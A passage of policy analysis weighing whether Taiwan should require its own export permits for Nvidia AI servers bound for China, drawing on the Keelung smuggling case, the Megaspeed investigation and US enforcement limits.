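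American law already requires a licence to send an Nvidia server from Taiwan to China and, since November, to Malaysia or Indonesia. A company that obeys the law has therefore checked its customer before any Taiwanese official sees the paperwork. On this view, requiring a second permit would delay honest exporters and give the two governments little new information. The argument is stronger than it was in October because the new American licence requirement covers Indonesia, the main route in the Keelung case.

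The Keelung case is also the best evidence against the argument. American rules already prohibited those sales without a licence, and prosecutors say the 74 servers reached China anyway. BIS cannot inspect shipments at a Taiwanese port. The United States and Taiwan have no extradition treaty, so a 20-year American sentence may not deter a trader who never leaves the island. Five years in a Taiwanese prison is a much more credible threat, even though the sentence is shorter.

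The Megaspeed investigation shows how slowly American enforcement can work abroad. According to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments, reported by ABC News, Commerce began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Its agents carried out on-site checks the next month with Singapore's law enforcement. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. Taiwanese police would be more useful to Washington in such an inquiry if sending the servers to China were itself a crime in Taiwan.

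A law of its own would also let Taiwan prosecute export offences while American departments delay or disagree. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have delayed to protect relations with China.

Still, a Taiwanese permit requirement might not have stopped the Keelung group, because the documents that allegedly deceived Nvidia could have deceived Taiwanese officials too. The requirement would be more useful for supporting customs seizures and prosecutions than for checking whether a buyer is honest. It would also be nearly useless against remote rental of chips, because the evidence is in a foreign data centre's customer accounts.

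Taiwan has another reason to copy the rules, even if doing so helps catch few smugglers. BIS warned in November that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule. It may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements or lowering a country's standing in the American export-control system. Such measures could hurt Taiwan far more than the extra paperwork would hurt its exporters.

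The benefit is therefore greatest for shipments by small traders and resellers, and smallest for companies such as Foxconn that already apply for American licences. The ministry could reduce the duplication by quickly approving exporters who present a valid BIS licence for the same goods and buyer. Its officials could then spend their time on shipments without one.
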